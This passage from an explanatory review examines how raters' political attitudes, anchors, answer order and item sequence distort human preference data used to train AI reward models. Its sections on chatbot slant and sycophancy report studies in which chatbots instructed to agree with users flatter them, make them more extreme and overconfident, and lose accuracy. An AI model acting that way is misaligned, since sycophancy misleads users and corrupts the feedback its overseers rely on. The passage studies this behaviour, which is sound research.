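| Share of neutral viewers who would turn more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

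Each side thought the programmes favoured the other. The 3.8-point gap in the first row is about 2.3 standard deviations (calculated from the reported test statistic and group sizes), which is very large for psychology.

Vallone and colleagues considered two explanations. The first is that partisans may agree on what a programme contains but disagree about what a fair programme would contain. A viewer who thinks the truth is nearly all on one side will regard an even split as a distortion. The second is that partisans may perceive or remember different programmes. The second and third rows of the table support this explanation, because counting favourable and unfavourable references is closer to a question of fact. The last row also supports it, because partisans would presumably like to think that neutral viewers will come round to their side, yet both groups expected the opposite.

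When the researchers controlled for what each student thought the programmes contained, the two sides still differed strongly in how biased they found the programmes. Both explanations therefore seem to contribute. However, the students answered from memory, so a viewer may have seen the same references as everyone else and remembered mainly the upsetting ones.

It is hard to say which side was wrong. The neutral students answered more like the pro-Israeli students on every item. But only the neutral students who knew relatively little about the conflict thought the programmes were biased against Israel, and those who considered themselves better informed fell midway between the two sides.

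Partisans who rated their own knowledge higher saw more bias against their side. The correlation was .31 among pro-Israeli students, who saw bias against Israel, and .41 among pro-Arab students, who saw bias in its favour. Vallone and colleagues suggest that people who know more can think of more facts that a programme left out. Knowledge also correlated with emotional involvement at .74, so the study can't properly separate their effects. Still, a developer who recruits well-informed raters for political questions should not assume that they will be less likely to see slant that isn't there.

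### When a text seems closer and when it seems farther

Voters saw politicians' positions as closer to their own than they were, while the Stanford partisans saw news coverage as further from theirs. Distance from the perceiver's own view probably explains part of the difference. A preferred candidate's positions normally fall within a voter's latitude of acceptance, where social judgment theory predicts assimilation. News coverage of a bitter conflict includes claims from both sides, and a committed viewer finds some of them objectionable however balanced the coverage is.

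The failed studies after the 1980 election suggest that readers' involvement in an issue also matters. People who care little about it have less reason to notice an unfriendly sentence. Vague text makes it easier for readers to see agreement or hostility that isn't there, and which one they see seems to depend on what they expect of the source.

In 2004, Albert Gunther and Kathleen Schmitt gave people with strong views on genetically modified food the same text, presented as either a newspaper article or a student's essay. Readers thought the newspaper article was biased against their side, but not the essay. One explanation is that partisans worry that a biased text will influence a large audience, and few people will read a student's essay. An AI answer is probably more like the newspaper article, since its tone is impersonal and raters know that a huge number of people may read similar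 answers.

Ratings also depend a lot on what the rater has to judge. A rater asked "Where does this answer stand?" only has to identify its position, but one asked "Is this answer slanted?" has to compare that position with a fair middle, and people on opposite sides disagree about where the middle is. Suppose the two raters from the gun-control example both correctly place an answer at 4. The supporter considers 5 a fair middle, so she says the answer leans a point against gun control. The opponent considers 3 fair, so he says it leans a point in favour. They make opposite complaints even though they agree on the answer's position.

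A developer who only asks about slant can't tell this disagreement from a misreading of the text.

### Two studies of the death penalty

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) ran the best-known experiment on judged quality, in which people evaluated research. Guess and Coppock (2020) describe the original results in detail and repeat the experiment in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*

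Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates about capital punishment and selected 48 with strong, consistent views, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it doesn't. One study used murder rates over time, and the other compared states with and without the death penalty. The researchers varied which method went with which result so that students' distrust of one method would not distort the averages.

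The student first saw only the result of a study, then read a description of the method and some criticisms of it. The student then rated how well the researchers had done the study and how convincing it was, from −8 to 8, wrote a short explanation, and repeated the procedure for the other study.

Guess and Coppock's version had 118 online participants in 2014. These are the average ratings of how well the researchers had done each study:

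| Raters | Study finding deterrence | Study finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 24 supporters of the death penalty, original | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| 24 opponents, original | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| 50 supporters, 2014 | 4.02 | 0.78 |
| 68 opponents, 2014 | −0.56 | 2.25 |

In both experiments, both camps rated the study that agreed with them about two to three points higher than the other. They also found it more convincing, by 4.1 points among supporters in the 2014 experiment. Few results from 1970s social psychology have replicated this well. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found substantial biased assimilation in four studies in which people judged essays on two controversial issues.

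The original students did not rate the studies that supported them very highly. The opponents even gave theirs a slightly negative mark, and the gap between their marks for the two studies came mostly from how harshly they marked the opposing one. Consistent with this, in the two experiments in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), people spent longer on arguments that went against their beliefs, put more work into refuting them and judged them weaker. Charles Taber and Milton Lodge later reported a similar pattern for political arguments. A rater can therefore be both thorough and biased if they mainly scrutinise answers they dislike, so time spent on a task would be a poor check for this bias.

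Lord and colleagues also concluded that mixed evidence drives people apart, but this claim has held up less well than their first. They had asked people to report how their own attitudes changed after reading both studies. Supporters of the death penalty said they had become more favourable to it, by 1.5 points, and opponents said they had become less favourable, by 1.7. Guess and Coppock found the same self-reported change, but they write that no replication that measured attitudes before and after has found polarization on average.

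They also point out that the original experiment had no control group, since everyone read one study on each side. In their larger experiment, they randomly varied how many studies of each kind people read. Liberals were initially more doubtful than conservatives that the death penalty reduces crime. Each study that found deterrence raised liberals' belief in it by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for their starting views and other characteristics. Each study that found no deterrence lowered conservatives' belief by 0.50 points.

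Individuals do sometimes become more extreme after seeing mixed evidence, but Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, describe real polarization as infrequent. They distinguish it from moving from neutral to a moderate view, which they would rather call "articulating a position".

So people can give a low rating to an unwelcome study and still learn from it. That is good news for democratic debate but less so for AI training, because raters record how good an answer seemed rather than how much it changed their minds.

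### Whether the discount is rational

Biased assimilation may be ordinary Bayesian reasoning, in which people weigh new evidence together with what they already believe. A reader with good reasons for a belief should be suspicious of evidence against it. If a study reports that cigarettes prevent lung cancer, for example, the sensible conclusion is that something went wrong with the study.

Take a supporter who is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder (these numbers are invented). She thinks half of the studies on the subject are sound. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time, and a flawed one is no better than a coin toss. She then reads a study that finds no deterrence. If the study is sound, the chance of this result is

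0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

If it is flawed, the chance is 0.5. By Bayes' rule,

P(sound, given no deterrence) = (0.5 × 0.18) / (0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.26

If the same study had found deterrence, 0.82 would replace 0.18 and her probability that the study is sound would be 0.62. The methods section is the same in both cases, but without making any mistake she judges the study far more likely to be sound when its finding agrees with her.

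By the same rule, her confidence in deterrence should still fall from 90% to about 79%, even though she thinks the study is probably flawed. A second study with the opposite result takes her back to 90%. Similarly, Guess and Coppock found that participants moved towards the evidence regardless of their starting view. As they note, Alan Gerber and Donald Green had already argued in 1999 that people can update on evidence they consider poor.

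Lord and colleagues accepted that it can be reasonable to doubt a study that contradicts a well-supported belief. They objected to people then strengthening that belief with evidence they had used it to filter. If the supporter throws out the first study and counts only the second, she ends up at about 95%, even though the two studies cancel out.

Reasoning and bias both predict that people will rate the same method differently when its results are reversed, so a gap in the ratings can't distinguish between them. The size of the gap is more informative. If the supporter had been only 60% sure, Bayes' rule would give 46% and 54% instead of 26% and 62%, shrinking the gap from 36 points to 8. An experimenter could therefore ask people how sure they are and how many studies in the field they trust, show them a study with a randomly chosen result, and compare the actual gap with the predicted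 one. It would also help to compare people who are equally sure but care about the issue to different degrees. Bayes' rule predicts the same gap however much they care, while bias from involvement should make the gap larger for those who care more.

Another test is to ask raters about features that don't depend on whether the conclusion is true, such as whether a quotation is accurate or whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Having good evidence for deterrence doesn't justify calling a quotation fake when anyone can check it. If raters still give lower scores to the side they oppose on such questions, prior knowledge is a weak explanation.

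Raters who rationally discount claims that contradict their beliefs cause some of the same problems in preference data as biased raters. If a rater marks an answer down because it contradicts a false belief, the reward model learns from that rating whether or not the rater's reasoning was sound. The Bayesian defence of such discounting also applies mainly to facts. Much of the disagreement over whether the state may execute anyone is about values, and a rater who finds the other side's case badly argued can't justify that judgement by what the evidence usually shows.

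### Perceived slant in chatbot answers

In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 10,007 Americans how slanted AI answers seem. The participants made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 language models on 30 political topics, comparing the answers head to head without knowing which model had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) summarises the study.

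Republicans and Democrats agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards Democratic views. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. The exceptions were mostly from Google. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that one Gemini 2.5 Pro model had an average slant of −0.02, with no slant on 21 topics, a Democratic slant on six and a Republican slant on three.

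Hall's *AI's Political Architecture* (Free Systems) presents results for five major models from the late summer of 2025. Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats or independents did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five. This difference is much milder than in the Beirut result, where partisans disagreed about the direction of the bias. People on both sides can notice when an answer clearly leans one way. Party membership is also a less precise measure than a person's own position on an issue such as the death penalty, and many of the 10,007 people probably cared little about some of the topics.

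The remaining gap is in the direction of contrast, since each party placed the answers farther from its own end of the scale than the other party did. This may only mean that the parties differ on where the middle is, as with the two raters who both placed an answer at 4.

The study also asked about quality, and Republicans and Democrats each rated answers slanted toward their own party higher than members of the other party did. But both groups, along with independents, rated answers that counted as unslanted much higher than slanted ones. Hall takes this to mean that Americans on the whole don't want political flattery from AI.

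This result is encouraging for anyone who trains models on human judgements, and it qualifies the findings of the death-penalty experiments, where nobody could choose a balanced option. But it depends on "unslanted" meaning the same thing to different people. If raters tend to call an answer unslanted when it matches their own view, a preference for agreement will look like a preference for neutrality. Sorting the answers by how slanted the other party's raters judged them to be would show how much of Hall's result remains.

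Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also instructed the models to be neutral. People then saw less slant, especially if they were Republicans, and reported being more satisfied. Grimmer told Fox Business that the neutral answers contained more "ambivalent-type terms". A model can add such terms without changing which facts and arguments it includes, so a low slant rating may partly reflect cautious wording.

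### Agreeable chatbots seem unbiased

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of agreement more directly in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with users and flatter them. The researchers instructed chatbots to agree or disagree with people in three experiments with 3,285 participants.

In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot told to affirm their view, another with a chatbot told to question it, and a third with a chatbot that had no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and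 universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people, added models from Anthropic and Google.

People viewed the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. The chatbots told to agree supported gun control with some people and opposed it with others, so participants called opposite positions unbiased. Unlike the Stanford students, these participants did not all see the same text, and a chatbot that keeps questioning someone's beliefs may seem biased partly because of its manner. But that doesn't explain why people failed to notice bias in a chatbot that agreed with them.

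This makes it harder to take Hall's result at face value. People who say they want unbiased answers may be sincere and still reward answers that agree with them, if they see those answers as unbiased.

In the third experiment, the researchers tested facts and validation separately by having some chatbots present facts about the topic and others only affirm or dispute the person's view. One-sided facts explained why agreeable chatbots made people more extreme and more certain, while validation explained how much people enjoyed the conversation. If enjoyment affects ratings, a rater could reward an answer for its warmth even when its facts didn't persuade them.

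*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that even a perfect Bayesian who receives data chosen to fit their current belief will grow more confident in it without getting closer to the truth. This weakens the Bayesian defence of biased assimilation, because a reader's doubts about unwelcome evidence are only as justified as the belief they rest on.

A study that compares only agreement with disagreement cannot show whether people reward agreement or punish disagreement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) therefore uses as its main comparison a neutral chatbot that presents several perspectives without supporting or opposing the user's side. Two of its studies add a chatbot that challenges the user. The same three-way comparison would suit research on raters, provided that people on both sides of an issue are asked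 whether the neutral version seems neutral.

People can rate a chatbot lower for putting accuracy before agreement, even when it is more accurate. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four versions of a chatbot on everyday tasks, including an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the objective version got 81.9% of questions right when a simulated or real user pushed back, the version without special instructions got 59.6%, and the most sycophantic got 8.7%. But people rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the one without special instructions. The accuracy scores come from a separate test, so they don't show that people marked down particular correct answers, and people may instead have disliked the objective version's manner.

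Expectations about the source can have an effect of their own. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which some Republicans read a warning that models like ChatGPT may lean left, and some Democrats read that such models may lean right. The warnings made the model less persuasive. The researchers changed what people believed about the source without changing the model, which avoids the old difficulty with Humphrey and Nixon. The result also gives developers a reason to hide from raters which company's model wrote an answer, since a rater who has heard that the company is on the other side politically may read the same words differently.

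## Whether pairwise choice removes the effect that graded ratings show

If a rater's attitude mainly changes how they use a scale, asking them to choose between two answers can remove the effect when the question is where the answers stand on an issue. Someone who only has to say which of two answers is more favourable to gun control doesn't have to decide what a 5 or a 7 means. Developers already train mostly on choices between answers, but they usually ask which answer is better, and pairwise choice doesn't remove the effect of the rater's attitude on that judgement.

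### How a comparison can cancel a shift

Suppose a rater places a text with true position T at

judged position = s + m × T

Here s moves all the rater's placements up or down together, and m, a positive number, stretches or squeezes the scale. When the rater compares two texts, the difference between them is

(s + m × T₁) − (s + m × T₂) = m × (T₁ − T₂)

The shift s cancels out of the difference between two texts, and m can change the size of that difference but not its direction. Raters with very different values of s and m should therefore agree on which text is more favourable, apart from chance errors. Hinckley wanted this kind of agreement between opposed groups of judges, and his hostile and friendly white judges came close to it.

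Pairwise choice also cancels uneven distortions, as long as they keep the texts in order. This matters because *The effects of judges' attitudes on ratings of attitude statements* rejects the "rubber-band" model, in which a judge's attitude stretches the scale like elastic, as a satisfactory account of how people rate statements. The displacement formula from social judgment theory describes an uneven distortion that preserves order. It sets a text's apparent distance from the rater's own view at (1 − a) times its true distance. Because a is positive for nearby texts and negative for remote ones, the multiplier grows with distance, for example from 0.5 for a nearby text to 1.2 for a remote one. Assimilation and contrast therefore change the gaps between texts but not their order.

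The order can still change if one text is vaguer than the other. Suppose a vague answer on gun laws belongs at 4 on the seven-point scale and a clear one at 4.3, and that committed raters contrast the vague answer more (a = −0.3) than the clear one (a = −0.1). An opponent of gun control at 1 places the vague answer at 4.9 and the clear one at 4.63, so he picks the vague one as more favourable to gun control. A supporter at 7 places the vague answer at 3.1 and the clear one at 4.03, so he picks the clear one. These numbers are invented, but LaFave and Sherif note that people with opposing views differed most over the supposedly neutral statements, where such reversals are most likely.

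### Tests of the two formats

A direct test would have people with opposed attitudes judge the same statements using both graded ratings and pairwise choices. Most of the classic studies used only graded ratings. In *A Psychophysical Investigation of the Influence of Attitude on the Judgement*, students judged how favourable 18 statements were to the church. The more a student favoured the church, the higher they rated the favourable statements and the lower they rated the neutral and unfavourable ones. This pattern looks like a stretched rating scale, an effect that pairwise comparison should cancel. The researchers derived four scales from the judgements, but none of them used choices between pairs.

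Kelley, Hovland, Schwartz and Abelson came closer to the right design in 1955 with *The Influence of Judges' Attitudes in Three Methods of Scaling*. Swindell (1972), in *An investigation into perverting influence in catogory assessment scales*, counts it among the most notable demonstrations that attitudes affect scale values, but he doesn't give a separate result for each method. We therefore can't tell from his summary whether attitudes mattered less under one method than another.

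Swindell's own experiments used black discs and circles, so political attitudes played no part in the judgements. The experiments show how a graded scale affects judgements in that case, but they can't show whether a comparison cancels the effect of attitude.

In the first experiment, 42 students at Durham University sorted 72 discs, between 4 and 7 centimetres across, into eleven boxes, with copies of the smallest and largest discs on display. They put too many discs towards the large end. Their placements varied most for the middle-sized discs, as LaFave and Sherif's students' placements did for the middle descriptions. So some of the variation in LaFave and Sherif's study probably comes from sorting things into ordered piles rather than from politics.

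Sixteen students then sorted two packs of circles. One pack had 74 circles covering the whole range of sizes, and the other had 45 of the same circles, without the smallest and the middle-sized ones. Students who started with the smaller pack spread its circles over the boxes differently from students who saw the same circles in the full pack. Swindell took this as support for Upshaw, because people seemed to fill the gaps in a range with whatever lay next to them. Choosing between two circles should be less prone to this problem, since the person doesn't have to spread anything over a range. Swindell argued that people can more sensibly say that X has more of something than Y than say how much X has. He also reports that the psychologist Lee Cronbach had recommended forced choices in 1950, to get round people's habits in using response categories.

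The same students compared circles in threes, once by putting all three in order and once by judging the three possible pairs separately. Ranking put about 70% of the pairs in the right order, against 66% for separate judgements, and was also faster. In a further experiment, ten students needed 2.6 seconds per pair when they ranked three cards at a time and 1.2 seconds when they ranked twelve, with no detectable loss of accuracy. Swindell estimated that one person would need two and a half hours to judge every pair in the 74-circle pack separately, 45 minutes to rank the circles in groups, and 15 minutes to sort them into boxes.

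This is good news for developers who have raters rank several answers at once, but circles differ only in size. As Swindell points out, people can compare two items only on something they have in common, and statements of opinion may not vary in just one respect. A rater choosing the better of two political answers may compare their accuracy, their tone or the side they take.

### What remains when the question is which answer is better

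Thurstone used pairwise choice to measure statements, by asking which of two was more militaristic, and to measure people's attitudes, by asking which of two nationalities they preferred. Looking back on the nationalities study in *The Measurement of Value*, he called paired comparisons a "far more sensitive method for appraising attitudes" than scales made of statements. That sensitivity implies that pairwise choices still reflect the chooser's attitude.

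A simple formula shows why a preference behaves differently. Suppose that answers and raters all have a position on one scale, with 0 in the middle, and that a rater likes an answer less the farther it is from their own view:

value of A = q_A − λ × (p_A − o)²

Here q_A is the quality of answer A, p_A is its position, o is the rater's own position, and λ says how much distance matters to the rater. If λ is zero, the rater cares only about quality. Political scientists use formulas like this for voters choosing between candidates. Subtracting the value of a second answer, B, gives

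d = (q_A − q_B) − λ × (p_A² − p_B²) + 2λ × o × (p_A − p_B)

The square of the rater's own position cancels because it lowers the value of both answers equally, so pairwise choice does remove that part of the effect. The difference in quality is the same for every rater, and so is the middle term, which penalises whichever answer is farther from the centre. But the last term still contains o, the rater's position. It disappears only if the rater doesn't care about distance, is exactly at the centre, or is comparing two answers with the same position.

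For example, suppose that answer A recommends gun licences and stands at +1, while answer B recommends only stricter enforcement of existing laws and stands at −1. They are equally good, and λ is 0.25. The middle term is zero because both answers are equally far from the centre, so

d = 2 × 0.25 × o × 2 = o

The Bradley–Terry formula turns this difference into a probability of picking A, which is 73% for a rater at +1, 50% for a rater at 0 and 27% for a rater at −1. These probabilities differ even though no rater has used a scale or misjudged where the answers stand.

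The effect is largest when the answers are close in quality. If A were three points better than B, the rater at +1 would pick it 98% of the time and the rater at −1 would still pick it 88% of the time. This fits common experience, since people with opposed politics can agree that an answer is hopeless. People who are more involved in an issue probably have a larger λ. If λ were 0.5, the split between equally good answers would be 88% to 12%.

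Contrast can also affect the choice through this formula, even though it doesn't change the order of the answers. Suppose the rater at +1 sees B at −1.4 instead of −1. She still knows which answer is more favourable to gun control, but B seems 2.4 points away from her instead of 2, so her chance of choosing A rises from 73% to 81%.

The formula is an illustration, and nobody has estimated λ from the studies described so far, but the death-penalty experiments show the pattern it implies. Supporters and opponents each gave higher average marks to the study that agreed with them. Shifting or uniformly stretching the rating scale could not reverse the order of the two studies in this way. If Lord, Ross and Lepper had asked which study was better done, the two groups would presumably have tended to choose different ones.

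A check for consistency won't reveal the problem either. Statisticians look for circular choices, where a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as a sign that the person was guessing or judging different things at different times. Swindell describes one such test, by Maurice Kendall. A rater who always prefers the answer closest to their own view makes no circular choices, and so passes.

### Three questions about the same pair

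A rater's own position therefore may or may not cancel out, depending on what the rater has to compare. The table gives the chance that each rater picks answer A in the earlier example of two equally good answers at +1 and −1.

| Question | Rater at +1 | Rater at −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Which answer leans further towards gun control? | 88% | 88% |
| Which answer is better? | 73% | 27% |
| Which answer is more neutral? | 57% | 43% |

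For the gun control question, d is the difference between the two positions, which is 2. Each rater makes some errors, but their own views don't affect d. This holds as long as whatever distorts their placements keeps the answers in order, and the vague answer example shows that it might not.

To answer the question about neutrality, a rater has to compare both texts with a neutral point, and raters may not share one, even though the question seems to ask only about the text, like the question about gun control. Suppose each rater's neutral point lies some fraction k of the way from 0 to their own view, and that they prefer answers closer to that point in the same way as before (λ = 0.25). If k is 0, everyone has the same neutral point, and A and B are equally far from it, so both raters are at 50%. The table assumes that k is 0.3, which puts the neutral points at +0.3 and −0.3. If k is 1,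 each rater's neutral point is their own view, and the question about neutrality gives the same 73% and 27% as the question about quality.

There is some reason to think k is above zero, because participants in the experiments by Rathje, Ye and colleagues called chatbots that agreed with them unbiased, whichever side the chatbots took. The experiments don't show how large k is for trained raters working from a written definition of neutrality. Still, a developer can't assume that having raters choose the more neutral of two answers will remove politics from their judgement.

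A choice also discards information that a grade would have kept. In a 1966 article that Swindell cites, the market researcher Albert Blankenship objected that the winner of a set of comparisons may only be the best of several bad options. If both answers are badly slanted, the rater still has to choose one, and the record is the same as if the chosen answer had been fair.

### Recent comparisons of the two formats

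Studies that compare ratings with choices usually measure how well raters agree with each other. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three categories of painting. Each expert scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition. They also compared pairs of these paintings on the same qualities, with ties allowed. Differences between the two sets of results therefore can't be due to different experts or different paintings.

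The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. Agreement was higher for choices in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality, and the advantage tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception. The advantage remained when the researchers matched the number of judgements. Without matching, an expert made 612 comparisons for each quality but gave only 50 ratings, which might have made the rankings from choices more stable.

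This is good evidence that comparisons remove differences in how people use a scale. The experts' choices showed which painting was better, but their ratings were still needed to establish how good each one was. Zhao and colleagues used two methods to convert the choices into scores, with ratings the experts agreed on as fixed points. Without those fixed points, the average gap between the two methods' scores grew from 0.16 to 0.28 on the five-point scale.

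These results don't show that the experts' choices were free of bias. Zhao and colleagues chose Chinese painting partly because experts judge it by the field's explicit criteria, so the five experts could have agreed because they had similar training. Choices also did better in another test, which checked whether the rankings separated paintings of high, medium and low quality. But experts had set those three levels through discussion, so this test also measures agreement with expert opinion.

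Shared bias can even raise agreement. In the example with two equally good answers, imagine a large pool of raters who all stand at +1. Two of them make the same choice with a probability of

0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61

If half the pool stands at +1 and half at −1, the average probability that two raters agree falls to 0.50, because raters from opposite sides agree only 39% of the time. The one-sided pool looks more reliable, but its majority favours A for a reason unrelated to quality, so a developer who chose between the two pools by agreement would choose the biased one.

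Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared the formats on answers from language models. Raters first scored each of two answers from 0 to 4 on several qualities, including helpfulness, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers did not allow ties, hoping to keep raters from avoiding a choice, but raters could reject both answers as invalid.

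The choices did contain finer distinctions than the scores. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed an overall preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. A choice can therefore separate items that a judge in the sorting studies would have put in one pile. But a preference between two answers with the same score could reflect a small difference in quality, the rater's own taste or, for political answers, the rater's politics. The distance formula gives a rater's own position the most influence when the rater is forced to choose between close answers.

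The two formats also agreed closely, as preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness scores. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems, because the raters had scored the answers just before choosing, and most people would try to be consistent.

The agreement figures also need careful interpretation. Wang and colleagues used a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was only 0.489 for the raw preferences. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those were far apart, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs with no overall preference, which were 22% of the samples. Kappa for the helpfulness scores in the original dataset had reached 0.791.

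As with HelpSteer3-Preference, this filtering can remove a political minority along with careless raters. Suppose five people judge a pair of answers on gun control, using a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Three supporters of gun control give 3, 3 and 2, and two opponents both give −3. The rule keeps the three supporters, whose scores hardly differ, and records that the second answer is much better. With three opponents and two supporters, it would record the opposite. Kappa would be high either way, because the rule removes the people who disagreed.

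Raters in this dataset also leaned towards the second answer in both formats. When choosing, they preferred the second answer in 41.6% of cases and the first in 36.5%. When scoring helpfulness, they rated the second answer higher in 39.3% of cases and the first higher in 33.9%. The second answers may have been better, if stronger models happened to write more of them. Or raters may have favoured whatever they read last, and if so, choosing instead of scoring did nothing to correct that bias.

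Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks covering chat, safety, reasoning, mathematics and code. In each task, the model must give the better of two answers a higher score. The best model trained on helpfulness scores alone got 93.0%, and the best one trained from scratch on choices got 92.7%. Because RewardBench supplies the right choice for every task, these results show that the two formats work about equally well where people already accept one answer as better, but they don't show how well either works where people don't.

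## Anchors that the rating task itself supplies

The raters in *HelpSteer2-Preference* who leaned towards the second answer may have done so regardless of their views on the subject. A rating task shows people more than the item they are judging, and anything else they see can act as an anchor, such as a rival answer, earlier items, a scale and sometimes a suggested label.

### Estimates that stay near an arbitrary number

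In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was higher or lower than a number that a wheel of fortune had supposedly picked, and then asked for their own estimates. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) reports that the average estimate was 45% after a wheel number of 65 and 25% after a wheel number of 10. The 20-point difference between the estimates was about 36% of the 55-point difference between the anchors.

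This is assimilation, as with the 141-gram weight, but the anchor doesn't have to be close. People gave higher estimates of Gandhi's age at death after considering whether he lived to 140. Expertise doesn't prevent the effect. In a study by Northcraft and Neale, experienced estate agents inspected a house, and the listing price they had seen changed their valuations by more than $7,000.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too early. For example, someone who finds anything between 25% and 45% plausible would stop at 45% when adjusting down from 65%, and at 25% when adjusting up from 10%.

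If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four studies with 898 people and found no such effect. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was half or twice the true length. The high hints raised estimates by about 1,570 kilometres on average. A time limit cut the median time from 266 seconds to 124 but did not significantly strengthen the effect. However, the hurried group did not report feeling more pressed, which makes this study a weaker test. Anchoring disappeared in the study where people chose between two options instead of giving a number, but that task was about counts of the letters b and d, so the result may not extend to pairwise preference judgements.

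Mussweiler and Strack's own explanation is selective accessibility. A person who is asked whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks first tests whether it might cost exactly that by recalling facts that fit, such as the prices of a Mercedes or a BMW. Those facts then come to mind most easily when they make their own estimate, so the estimate comes out high. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, used this model to predict that anchoring should fail if the final question would bring the same facts to mind anyway.

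This account is also in doubt, so the effect is much better established than its cause. Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) report failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory, and Röseler and colleagues consider the model falsified.

The cause of anchoring would affect which ratings change. Suppose a screen suggests a slant score of 6 out of 7 for an answer. A rater who adjusts from that number might go down to the highest score they can defend, which changes only the slant score. A rater who looks for evidence that fits a 6 will notice slanted phrases, and may then also mark the answer down for accuracy and tone.

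### The answer read first

A rater may favour an answer because of its position on the screen. For human raters, the evidence is mostly reassuring. Wang and colleagues found a lean of about five percentage points. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which randomised the order of the answers, people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. Three AI judges all leaned towards it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it more than 60% of the time. *PARIKSHA* (2024) repeated a tenth of its comparisons with the two answers swapped, and more than 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same.

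Position may still decide close cases, and an average over easy and hard comparisons would hide this. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

The first answer can also become the standard for judging the second, as with Thurstone's handwriting specimens. The second answer then looks better after a weak first answer and worse after an excellent one. In a straight choice, this contrast would mostly exaggerate a difference that is already there. It does more harm to graded judgements, because the same answer could earn a 5 in one pair and a 3 in another. Counting how often people pick the second answer can't reveal the effect, because the contrasts can cancel across many pairs and leave an even split. To measure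 it, a researcher would have to pair the same answer with different ones.

### Items rated just before

Raters usually work through a long queue, so each item also follows another. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for traces of the previous item in the work of people paid online for small labelling tasks. They fitted the formula

current score = b₀ + b₁ × previous score + b₂ × reference score + noise

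The reference score represents the score the item deserves. If raters judged each item on its own, b₁ would be zero. A positive b₁ means that scores shift toward the previous score (assimilation), and a negative b₁ means that they shift away from it.

In one dataset, workers scored machine translations on a 100-point slider. For reliable workers b₁ was 0.030, a small but statistically clear assimilation, and for workers whose scores had failed quality checks it was 0.192. Among the reliable workers, b₁ fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they were still getting used to the scale at the start.

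The size of this effect is uncertain. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations above those that followed a low-scoring one, but a b₁ of 0.03 implies a gap of only about 0.07. The larger figure doesn't account for real differences between the translations. The smaller one is probably too low, because the reference score was the workers' own average. Everyone who rated a batch saw it in the same order, so that average included part of their shared error. For the same reason, averaging fifteen workers' scores only reduced the gap from 0.18 to 0.12. Mathur and colleagues point out that a separate random order for each worker would turn the error into noise that averages out.

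Yes-or-no labels showed the opposite effect. When workers with reasonable accuracy judged which of two events came first, the odds of giving a label were about 43% lower if they had just given that label than if they had just given the other. This may be contrast or the gambler's fallacy, where people expect the two labels to alternate and become suspicious of a run. Ratings of the emotions in news headlines showed no clear effect once the researchers removed the less accurate workers.

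Labels can also drift over the course of a batch. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, analysed labels that 908 Americans gave to 3,000 tweets, in batches of 50. The fiftieth tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive language". Later tweets may have seemed mild compared with the nasty ones before them, or the labellers may have been tired or bored, but the researchers could not tell which.

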